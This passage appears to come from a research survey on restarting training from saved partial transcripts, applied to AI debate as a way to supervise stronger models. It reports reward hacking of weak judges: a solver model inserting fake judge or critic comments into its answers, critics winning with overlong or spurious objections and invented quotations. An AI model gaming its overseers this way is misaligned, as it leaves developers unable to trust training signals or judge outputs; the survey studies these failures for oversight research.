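The opening can change even when it is masked. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixes and the 1,000 original problems, with the prefixes masked.

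This took about half as much computation as the strongest alternative, which first trained the model to imitate the correct solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison includes the computation used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with prefixes, then tested it on the same problems without them. Performance improved first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. They call this back-generalisation. It happens because the same network parameters produce every part of a solution, so learning to finish can change how the model begins. When all the training prefixes were very long, performance without a prefix took much longer to improve, but the improvement was still measurable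 after 800 steps.

The model also learned approaches other than the one in the prefix. On one problem, over half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. That share fell during training, while the share using an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem grew from under 2%. The same shift occurred when the model attempted the problem without a prefix.

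Back-generalisation makes the earlier worry about Bob's opening less serious, because learning to answer the passport objection might make him more willing to propose Bali, even before he has won many full debates with it. But the evidence comes from solutions written by a single author. In a debate, Alice's turns separate Bob's opening from his reply, and none of these studies tested transfer across an opponent's turns.

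Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding the prefixes doesn't change which policies are best at the original problems. This holds under certain assumptions, including that the prefixes come from correct solutions that some optimal policy would write. Such a policy can solve the full problem and also finish from the prefix, so the two goals don't conflict. An archive of debates would contain mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, so the proof would not cover it.

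### Which prefixes are worth resuming

Restarting from arbitrary points in failed solutions may achieve little. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate steps. For each problem, they sampled four solutions from the beginning and four from partway through a failed solution. One version chose the restart point at random, and the other asked the model to find its first mistake and restarted just before it.

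Random restarts performed about as well as GRPO. Restarting before the suspected mistake gave the best results on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and six of ten with another. In coding, restarting there reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts.

The models often misjudged where they had gone wrong. When Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the restart points in coding, about half of the chosen prefixes still contained the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was error-free and 16.3% when it was not. Some of this gap may arise because models locate their mistakes more easily on easier problems. Still, the gap is consistent with *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025), which found that prefixes from correct answers improved later reasoning and those from incorrect answers made it substantially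 worse.

Another response to bad prefixes is to train the model to abandon them. *Re²* (2026) describes a method that cuts solutions at random points and teaches the model when to start over. A debater is less free to start over because the judge and the opponent have already read its earlier turns.

Random choice works better when the stored prefixes come from successful solutions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep a buffer of such prefixes and discard them after a fixed number of training steps. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that training should sample each prefix s in proportion to

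d(s)σ(s),

where d(s) is how often the current model reaches s and σ(s) is the spread of rewards from there. If continuations succeed with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when half succeed.

Measuring p for every prefix would require many extra rollouts, so Wang, Liu and Wang estimate it from the prefix's position. For a prefix that covers a fraction α of a successful solution, the estimate is

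p̂ = (1 − α)p₀ + α,

where p₀ is the success rate from the original problem. Suppose that one attempt in eight succeeds. Halfway through that solution, p̂ is 0.56 and σ is about 0.50. Nine-tenths of the way through, p̂ is 0.91 and σ is 0.28, so the program picks the halfway prefix about 1.75 times as often.

They tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which a model follows written instructions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged a 30.4% success rate without restarts and 47.6% with the full method. Choosing uniformly from the buffer gave 46.1%, while filling the buffer once and never updating it gave 36.7%. In three repeated runs, the full method averaged 48.2% and uniform choice 44.0%, but results varied considerably between runs. Refreshing the buffer seems to matter more than the exact priority, although the fixed-buffer result comes from a single run.

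This doesn't show that old prefixes are harmful, because the fixed buffer also lacked new ones. In a debate archive, discarding prefixes by age would remove the early, half-finished ideas that Retrospective Replay is designed to keep. A fairer test of those ideas would add new prefixes while retaining some old ones.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the buffer initially contained prefixes from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. With a small Llama model, average accuracy was 15.4% under GRPO, 17.1% with uniform restarts from a fixed set of DeepSeek-R1 prefixes, and 19.1% with the full method. Uniform restarts from the fixed set therefore achieved almost half of the gain without prioritizing prefixes or updating the buffer.

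Uniform choice worked here, which probably doesn't contradict the poor results of random restarts in Samanta and colleagues' work, because their prefixes came from failures. But a debate archive that kept only one side's wins would leave out the exchanges that side needs to revisit, such as the one about the passport, which Bob lost.

Zhu and colleagues use both successful and failed prefixes. Their program samples eight solutions to a problem. If only one or two succeed, it starts another group from a prefix of a successful solution. If six or seven succeed, it starts the next group from a prefix of a failed one, which makes the task harder. The program adjusts the prefix length over time to keep the success rate near 50%, where the contrast between good and bad solutions is greatest. Four successes and four failures give 16 possible pairs of a success with a failure, while one success and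 seven failures give only seven.

On software tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model, this method reached the baseline's best level in about half the time. In a smaller mathematics experiment, training scores levelled off after 110 steps, compared with 211 without restarts. They took 186 steps when restarts used only successful prefixes, so most of the saving depended on practice from bad positions. The equivalent in debate would be to take a debater that wins too easily and restart it from a point where it is losing.

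### Checkable answers and judged debates

In mathematics, a correct continuation is good evidence that the model has solved the problem. But Bob could win a restarted debate simply because Alice argued badly or the judge made a mistake, so it would make little sense to remove a prefix after one win. Even a position that Bob has mastered could become difficult again as Alice improves.

The choice of prefixes would also be less reliable. A value model for debate would learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so it could give its highest rating to a prefix after which the judge is easy to mislead. A 50% win rate could mean that the argument is close or that the judge is guessing.

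Dou and colleagues ran one test without a checkable answer, using a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with Retrospective Replay to the PPO model in 31 of every 100 comparisons, preferred the PPO model in 25 and called the rest ties. The advantage is small, and the task had no opponent. *MEMO* (2026) restarts games between language-model agents from stored prefixes, but it does this to improve the agents' prompts and context instead of training the models. Samanta and colleagues list rewards that a program can't verify as an open problem for restart methods.

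## Language agents: letting a model choose which saved state to revisit

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment. It reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result and continues. A debate is more like this than like a mathematics solution, because Bob has to respond to text he didn't write.

The methods for board games and mathematics mostly chose restart points with formulas based on quantities such as regret or entropy. For language agents, researchers have also tried showing the saved states to a model and asking it to pick one.

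### Go-Explore in text games

*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) applied Go-Explore to games in which the player reads about a room and types commands. The program turned each word of the room description into a list of 50 numbers representing its meaning, added the lists together and attached the current score. It then rounded the result so that similar observations shared a cell. Including the score helped the search find good routes much faster, but a debate has no score until the judge votes. Adding the lists together also discards word order, so "the passport arrives before the flight" and "the flight arrives before the passport" would share a cell.

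The games were deterministic, so the program could return to a cell by replaying the commands that had led there. It then explored by choosing random commands from the game's list of valid ones. In mazes with a coin 30 moves from the start, it needed about 205,000 commands to find the coin, including the replayed ones. Two reinforcement learning agents with a bonus for new discoveries needed 509,000 and 547,000. The search found a winning route in 4,279 of 4,440 cooking games.

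Madotto and colleagues expected the method to struggle in games that don't list the valid commands. XTX, a later system described in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022), learned both steps instead. One policy imitates promising past routes until the agent reaches the edge of what it has explored, and a second policy explores from there.

### Intelligent Go-Explore

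Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, trained nothing and gave three decisions to GPT-4:

1. Which state to return to. The model sees a numbered list of saved states and picks the most promising, which the instructions define as likely to lead to a solution or to more new states. The program then restores that state in the simulator.
2. Which action to try. The model takes between one and ten actions from the restored state, depending on the task. It also sees a list of the actions it has already tried there.
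3. Whether to keep a new state. The model decides whether each state it reaches is "interestingly new", meaning that it is novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. Where the archive grows quickly, the program saves everything first and asks the model to delete states that are outdated, exhausted or similar to a state with more progress.

The tests covered three environments. In Game of 24, the agent uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In the BabyAI grid worlds, the agent sees only part of the grid at a time. In the three TextWorld text games, the agent moves through a maze of rooms to find an object, cook a meal from a recipe or find a coin.

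Lu and colleagues compared their method with random actions, plain prompting, ReAct (which has the model write out its reasoning before each action) and Reflexion (which also has it reflect on its previous attempt). Every method had the same number of steps in the environment. The table gives success rates for the three tasks they analysed most closely.

| Task | Plain prompting | ReAct | Reflexion | Intelligent Go-Explore |
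|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| BabyAI, placing one object next to another | 12% | 48% | not run | 84% |
| TextWorld, cooking | 40% | 56% | 52% | 92% |

In the coin maze, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method to find the coin. On Game of 24, it solved all 100 problems within 150 operations and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, a standard procedure that follows one path to its end before backing up. It also worked when the grid world supplied images instead of text.

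Each method in the comparison had the same number of steps, but only Intelligent Go-Explore could return to a saved state partway through a task. Lu and colleagues removed the model's choices one at a time to find out how much each added.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
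| No filter on what enters the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |

The agent achieved little when it explored at random from saved states. The evidence that GPT-4 chose good states to return to is weaker. BabyAI and the cooking game had only 25 runs each. The drop from 84% to 48% in BabyAI is convincing, but the drop from 92% to 76% in the cooking game is a difference of only four runs and could be due to chance.

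The last row may be the most useful for debate. Without the list of actions already tried, GPT-4 did worse on Game of 24 than the version that chose states and actions at random, presumably because it kept repeating the same moves. Bob could also repeat himself after a restart, so a restart program could show him the replies he has already tried. But he might then learn to mention the expedited service only when he sees such a list, so training would also need debates without one.

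The filter shrank the BabyAI archive from about 204 states to 26, and the cooking archive from 22 to 4. It was needed partly because the model compares each new state with the whole archive. Lu and colleagues spent one to two dollars per task and suggested retrieving only the most similar states in larger archives. Debate training could produce many thousands of prefixes, so it would need a similar way to limit comparisons.

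The method's lead didn't depend entirely on GPT-4 or on helpful prompts. With Llama-3 400B, it solved 98% of the Game of 24 problems, against 68% for the best alternative. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it led Reflexion by only 86% to 80%, which was not statistically significant. When Lu and colleagues removed hints about how to solve the tasks, its success rate fell to 68% in BabyAI and 72% in cooking, still well above the alternatives.

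### GLoW and the meaning of "promising"

In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) object that "promising" is ill-defined when a model simply picks a state from a list. A saved state also lacks the history of how the agent got there and why it then got stuck. Their system, GLoW, keeps what the agent learns across the whole search separate from what it learns at one state.

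For the whole search, GLoW keeps the five routes that reached the highest scores. A model reads them and describes which places the agent has reached, where routes tend to fail and what seems to be missing. Kim and Hwang model this on a standard rule for balancing known rewards against exploration,

V̄(s) + c√(log N / nₛ),

where V̄(s) is the average reward from state s, nₛ is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits and c sets the weight on exploration. The first term favours states that have paid off, and the second favours states that the agent has rarely tried. GLoW replaces the second term with the model's estimate of what the agent could achieve by getting past an obstacle. If several good routes all end at the same troll, the position just before the troll has a modest score but high potential. In debate, this could pick out the exchange about the passport, where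 Bob keeps losing after a sound opening.

This makes the reasons for a choice more explicit, but the choice still depends on the model's judgement. GLoW prompts the model to choose the state that best fits the analysis and, among other things, "explores promising frontiers". This gives the model better evidence about which states are promising, but doesn't really define "promising".

At the selected state, the agent makes three attempts of up to 50 steps each. After each attempt, a model compares the attempts so far with one another and with the five best routes, then writes down which actions helped or hurt at a few key points. The next attempt can use these notes. The comparison approximates the advantage of an action,

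A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected reward from s overall. Kim and Hwang show that averaging over m attempts with the same action divides the variance of the estimate by m. Their proof assumes independent attempts, though, and each attempt here depends on notes about the earlier ones. With only three attempts, m is also small. The practical case for comparing attempts is simpler: they share the same past, so any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards.

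#### Results on Jericho

Kim and Hwang tested GLoW with GPT-4.1-mini on ten text adventures from the Jericho benchmark. The table compares GLoW's average score over three runs with the scores of their own version of Intelligent Go-Explore and the published scores of XTX, the strongest trained system overall. Dashes mark games without an XTX result.

| Game | Intelligent Go-Explore, 1,000 steps | GLoW, 1,000 steps | XTX, 800,000 steps |
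|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanter | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Zork1 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Zork3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Deephome | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Balances | 10.0 | 16.7 | 24.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| Detective | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |
| Temple | 13.7 | 13.0 | – |
| Ztuu | 15.0 | 29.3 | – |

GLoW beat Intelligent Go-Explore in seven games, tied in one and lost narrowly in two. Kim and Hwang write that it won eight, which doesn't match their scores. XTX beat GLoW in six of the eight games where both have results, often by a small margin, but it used 800 times as many steps. The trained and tree-search systems in the comparison all used between 100 and 1,600 times as many steps as GLoW, although Kim and Hwang claim only 100 to 800.

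These are savings in game steps, and GLoW starts with a model that already knows a lot about language and adventure games. Kim and Hwang tested whether GPT-4.1-mini had memorised the games by asking it for directions between locations. It answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly in every game, but this test could miss memorised puzzle solutions. In debate, every step needs a model anyway, so such savings would matter most if the judge were a person.

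Removing parts of GLoW usually lowered its scores, but three runs are too few to say how much each part contributes. In Ludicorp, the score fell from 73.7 to 54.7 without the comparison of attempts, and to 22.0 without any of the additions. In Zork1, removing the comparison lowered the average only from 73.0 to 70.0, well within the variation between runs.

The number of attempts per state also involves a trade-off, because more attempts at each state leave fewer chances to try other states. In Ludicorp, though, GLoW scored 53.3 with five attempts per state and 34.0 with one. Kim and Hwang chose three after seeing results on games in the benchmark, so the reported scores may be slightly inflated. Restarting debates from an archive would involve the same choice between sampling more replies to one prefix and visiting more prefixes.

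### Checking the model's judgement

Higher scores show that a model's choices can help, but they don't show what makes the model call a state interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of mathematics problems with people's. On 18 problems, the average ratings of 12 models accounted for roughly 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. The same comparison between two halves of the human group gave 72%, so some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

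However, the reasoning models gave almost the same ranking for interest as for difficulty, with a squared correlation of at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 among individual people. A model that ranks this way might fill a debate archive with complicated exchanges and discard the one that needs only a simple fact about passport processing times.

Agreement with people is also only an indirect test of the model's choices, because a prefix is worth keeping if the debaters discover something useful when they resume it. A training program could measure this by occasionally restarting from prefixes the model rejected and checking whether those restarts produce fewer new winning replies than restarts from the prefixes it chose.

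Models can also settle on a choice too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly chose which of two peers should do a task. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds each, most agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours less-tried options usually settled on the better peer while still trying the other. A debate archive could reserve some restarts for rarely visited prefixes, regardless of which ones the model chooses.

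In *LLM-First Search* (2025), the model also decides when to go back. At each step, it either continues on its current path or returns to the saved option it rated highest. Models vary greatly in how they use this freedom. When *DORA Explorer* (2026) had models choose between acting on their best guess and exploring, Llama-3.1 70B explored on 70% of steps in one text environment and 8% in another. The fixed restart probabilities used in board games are cruder, but they at least guarantee some exploration.

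Using a model to explore may narrow what the search finds. *State2State* (2026) describes a training method that collects states through random actions, partly because they take little compute and partly because a model might favor states that resemble familiar human tasks. Debate can't easily avoid this bias, since random words don't make an argument. Several different models could propose replies, although they may all overlook the same arguments.

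### Random seeds, extra rewards and state signatures

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2025) adapted Go-Explore in *Large Empirical Case Study* to test the security of a tool-using agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Their findings about method are relevant to any experiment that uses an archive.

Across 28 runs, the random seed affected the outcome more than the algorithm's settings did, and results varied eightfold between seeds. With only one run per method, the worse method could therefore easily appear better. Averaging over several seeds reduced this problem. The 28 runs also covered six research questions, an average of fewer than five runs per question, so the finer comparisons between settings are uncertain too.

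An archive may increase this variation, because an early discovery changes which states the program saves and therefore where it explores next. In a debate experiment, each repetition would need to start with an empty archive and repeat the whole training run. Restarting many debates from one finished archive would not show how much the results depended on luck in filling it.

Reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for signs of progress, consistently made results worse. Either exploration collapsed, as it did in 94% of runs, or the search reported 18 successes, all of them false. A bonus for replies that look like refutations could fail in the same way, by teaching Bob to write objections that sound decisive without showing that Alice is wrong.

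Bhatt and colleagues also found that simple state signatures, the summaries used to tell states apart, worked better than complex ones. An overly detailed signature can cause trivially different states to be counted as new. But a simple signature still has to record what matters, which in Montezuma's Revenge includes the room and the keys held.

### Search results and trained policies

Intelligent Go-Explore and GLoW both search while solving a problem and leave the model's weights unchanged. GLoW's score is the highest it reached at any point during a search, which is different from what the agent would score on a fresh attempt without the archive. In debate, such a search might find the expedited passport service in one transcript without making Bob more likely to mention it next time. Lu and colleagues suggest training on the routes their search finds, but did not test this.

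Madotto and colleagues took this second step by training networks to imitate the winning routes. Separate networks for each cooking game won 3,757 of the 4,440 games, fewer than the 4,279 for which the search had found a winning route. A single network for all the games won 2,326. When they held out 444 games for testing, a network trained on the others won 207 of them, compared with 37 for the best reinforcement learning baseline. The training clearly generalised, but much of what the search had found was missing from the general policy.

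In a more recent example, *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) built an archive of web pages and had models propose and attempt tasks from each page. Models had more successes starting from a saved page than from the home page, especially for pages deep in a site and for weaker models. Returning to more pages also widened the search. With 30 proposed tasks per site, agents visited 183 distinct pages when all the tasks came from one page and 260 when they came from 15 pages.

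Gandhi and Neubig then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,500 successful attempts, some of which started from the home page so that the model would also learn to navigate from there. Its success rate on the WebArena benchmark rose from 8.3% to 21.7%. A model trained on data from an earlier method without such resets reached 18.8%. The difference may not come entirely from the archive, because stronger models also supplied part of the training data, and only 29.5% of the successful attempts came from the Qwen model itself. Debaters built on frontier models would have no stronger model to imitate.

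Reinforcement learning can go beyond copying, but it still depends on what the model samples. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that training language agents mostly refines behaviour that the original model already shows. To counter this, it has the model write a strategy before acting and encourages variety among the strategies. After a restart, Bob could similarly choose a line of argument before writing his reply, so that ten samples would be less likely to all repeat the point about beaches.

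Imitating stored successes is also riskier in debate than in a deterministic text game, where a winning route keeps working. Bob's winning reply may fail once Alice has learned to answer it.

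## Debate training that already branches from partial transcripts

A restarted debate can still reflect an opponent's improvement if the current models write every new turn. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind already train debaters in roughly this way, although they don't keep an archive. In their August 2026 experiment, the training program keeps each debate unchanged up to a random turn and then generates several continuations from that point.

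### The DeepMind experiment

The debater is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the judge can solve about two-thirds of them without help. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment simulates using an older model to supervise the training of a newer one.

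Kenton and colleagues compared debates of two plies (Alice's solution and a critique) and three plies (adding Alice's rebuttal) against a one-ply baseline, in which the judge sees only the solution. They also trained a model on verified rewards, which a program assigns by comparing Alice's answer with a reference answer. This run gives a rough upper limit for training with a judge. The other runs used reference answers only to measure the results.

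The judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not on whether her reasoning is sound, so Bob can find a real error and still deserve to lose if the answer is right. This reduces debate's theoretical advantage, because a judge who has seen a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is wrong.

### Prefix-then-diverge

The branching scheme, which Kenton and colleagues call prefix-then-diverge, works as follows:

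1. For each problem, choose one ply at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Write the debate up to that ply, sampling each earlier turn once from the current model. This text is the prefix.
3. At the chosen ply, sample several independent responses.
4. Continue each response to the end of the debate, sampling any later turns once, and have the judge score the result.
5. Update the model only on the responses from step 3.

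This neither rewards nor penalizes the earlier turns, like the mathematics methods that mask the prefix. In a two-ply debate, about half the training is on solutions and half on critiques.

Like Go-Explore, the scheme separates reaching a state from exploring from it. When the program picks the second ply, Bob writes several critiques of the same solution, so any difference in their rewards comes from the critiques or from noise in the judging. But the current model writes a new prefix each time, and the program picks the ply without considering how promising it is, then discards the prefix afterwards. If all of Bob's critiques of a false solution fail, he may never see that solution again.

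In the holiday debate, suppose Bob now proposes Bali in only 1% of debates, and 5% of his replies to the passport objection would mention the expedited service. If the prefix contains Bali, at least one of eight sampled replies would mention the service about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). But because Bob so rarely proposes Bali, the chance of a discovery is only about 0.3%, even when the program picks the right ply. Restarting from a stored copy of the exchange would raise it to 34%. The figures are invented, but the hundredfold difference depends only on how rarely Bob still proposes Bali.

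Alice's solutions also get little testing, because each one receives only one critique when the program picks the first ply. If Bob refutes a false solution one time in five, it survives 80% of the time. The average reward over many debates is still correct, but any single update can easily reward the false solution.

### Accuracy and the judge's performance

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the one-ply baseline, 74.7% with two-ply debate and 77.3% with verified rewards, the upper limit. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that limit.

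Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the correct and incorrect answers that the judge labels properly, FP counts wrong answers it accepts, and FN counts right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge who accepts nearly everything looks accurate whenever most answers are right.

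In the baseline, the judge's score fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. She had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's score held steady for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know to stop training before it falls.

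Kenton and colleagues didn't compare their branching scheme with debate training that lacks it, so their results don't show that branching caused any of these gains. Debate training also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower training may explain some of the delay in judge hacking. The accuracy figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, while the upper limit comes from a single run. The reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

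The researchers also tested whether the debaters were still improving by matching each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob made clear progress for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they showed no clear sign of repeatedly forgetting and relearning old refutations. But this test can't distinguish whether Bob leveled off because he had learned every useful refutation or because he had stopped finding new ones.

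### Critics that win without a refutation

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques regardless of their content. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which restored the balance. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default without some such restriction. However, the limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error, and restarting the debate won't help if the refutation needs 300 words.

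Even with the limits, Bob rarely conceded by late in training. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose only when Alice lost. He learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, which often persuaded the judge. He also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which occasionally won him a few votes.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project that trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The accuracy of the solutions also rose in that project, but the critic increasingly won through spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and its developers had restricted the length of its reasoning, so the two experiments differ in several ways. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker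 AI Models Do Not*. They describe debate training as promising and preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

Alice can apparently improve even when Bob, the critic, argues badly. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, told Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict, and weakened the judge. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training. Alice soon ignored her instructions, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with normal prompts. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the critic has learned to refute false claims.

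Another experiment tested whether Bob could do better by training only him, on solutions from a fixed model. He learned to label solutions correctly reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. So Bob could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble using that knowledge to write critiques that persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its verdict. An archive would give Bob more attempts at critiquing the same solution, but that helps only if he can produce a critique that would persuade the judge.

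Frequent restarts could also make judge hacking worse. When Kenton and colleagues trained the one-ply baseline on a fifth of the problems, its training reward rose faster but its accuracy on new problems was lower. They suspect that the same tricks work on a judge across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If a small archive supplied most of the starting points, it would narrow the training data in a similar way.

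### An earlier scheme with two speeches per turn

In a predecessor to DeepMind's scheme, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater defended an assigned answer and spoke twice.

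Whenever it was the trained debater's turn, the program sampled two speeches instead of one and continued from both. Two turns therefore produced four complete debates. The value of an opening speech was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the two debates that followed from it. The program then turned the difference between two speeches' values into a target preference,

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁)),

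where r is a speech's value, σ is the logistic function and γ was 7. For example, suppose one opening leads to final confidences of 90% and 50% and the other to 60% and 40%. Their values are 0.7 and 0.5, and training aims for an 80% preference for the first opening. An opening with one poor follow-up can still come out ahead if the other follow-up is good. In the holiday debate, this would give Bali a second chance when Bob's first reply is about beaches.

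Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in two rounds and reused the first round's speeches in the second. They used the old speeches only as examples of better and worse arguments and never resumed a debate from them.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the debaters' second speeches, in which they could respond to each other, seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two sets of speeches by models that never saw each other's arguments.

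### Whether later plies change the result

A stored transcript is most useful for restarts when a later turn can change the outcome. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, tested rebuttals in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The table lists both papers' findings alongside those of the two training experiments.

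| Source | Tasks | Effect of the later plies |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Reading comprehension | One turn each was as good as two |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Programming and grid puzzles | No measurable change |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs | Better on the first two, worse on proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics | No gain with the standard judge, a clear gain with a weakened one |

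In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked the solutions less often when there was a critic. Further rounds didn't help there either. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show whether rebuttals could help debaters explore during training.

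The main evidence for a third ply comes from DeepMind's tests with a weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The judge's performance was most stable with three-ply debate, followed by two-ply debate and the baseline. Accuracy followed the same order, and the weakened judge with three plies was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with two.

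The extra turn didn't produce careful refutations. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than in the two-ply version. Part of the advantage may again come from slower training, since choosing randomly among three plies gives Alice's solutions only a third of the updates.

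#### Searching a complete tree of replies

Arcadia Alignment trained no debaters. For each of 28 questions, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. It then calculated what would happen if each side chose its best response from a limited number of samples. If n responses come at random from a pool of N, the chance that the one ranked k-th from the bottom is the best of them is

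(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Ten samples from a pool of 50 responses include the top one 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single sample. The researchers could therefore vary how strongly they selected each side's responses for winning without generating new ones.

Adding an ordinary critic generally raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critique from ten added almost nothing on average, and helped noticeably only in programming with rebuttals. In a follow-up calculation, the extra critiques were far more useful when the program averaged the judge's scores across them. This suggests that several critiques of one solution measure its quality better than the single critique it gets under prefix-then-diverge, which gives stored debates a use that has little to do with discovery.

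DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest, by contrast, that the critic's skill matters. Debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible, since choosing among ten samples is much weaker optimization than a full training run. Over thousands of updates, Alice could learn to satisfy a fixed critic in ways that ten samples would never reveal. Arcadia Alignment also thinks its solutions may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

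Results also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped because they could find an input that made the program fail. On another, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them made the results worse. More attempts from a stored solution would help on questions like the first five, but not on one like this.

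One critique succeeded even though its refutation was wrong. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A critic tested the program's formula on a centre with two neighbours and wrote that the formula gives 6 when the right answer is 4. The judge's confidence in the program fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. The formula is wrong, but so is the critic, because the right answer is 5: one step from the centre to the first neighbour and, on average, four more to reach the other. An archive that stored this exchange as a solved case would preserve a faulty refutation.

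The complete tree takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question. A fourth ply with 20 responses to each rebuttal would require another million calls. Arcadia Alignment considered a selective tree search, but it would have prevented the researchers from varying each side's effort afterwards, because each setting would have explored different branches. An archive would likewise make exploration much cheaper but leave no complete record for comparison.

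#### Debates with three turns each

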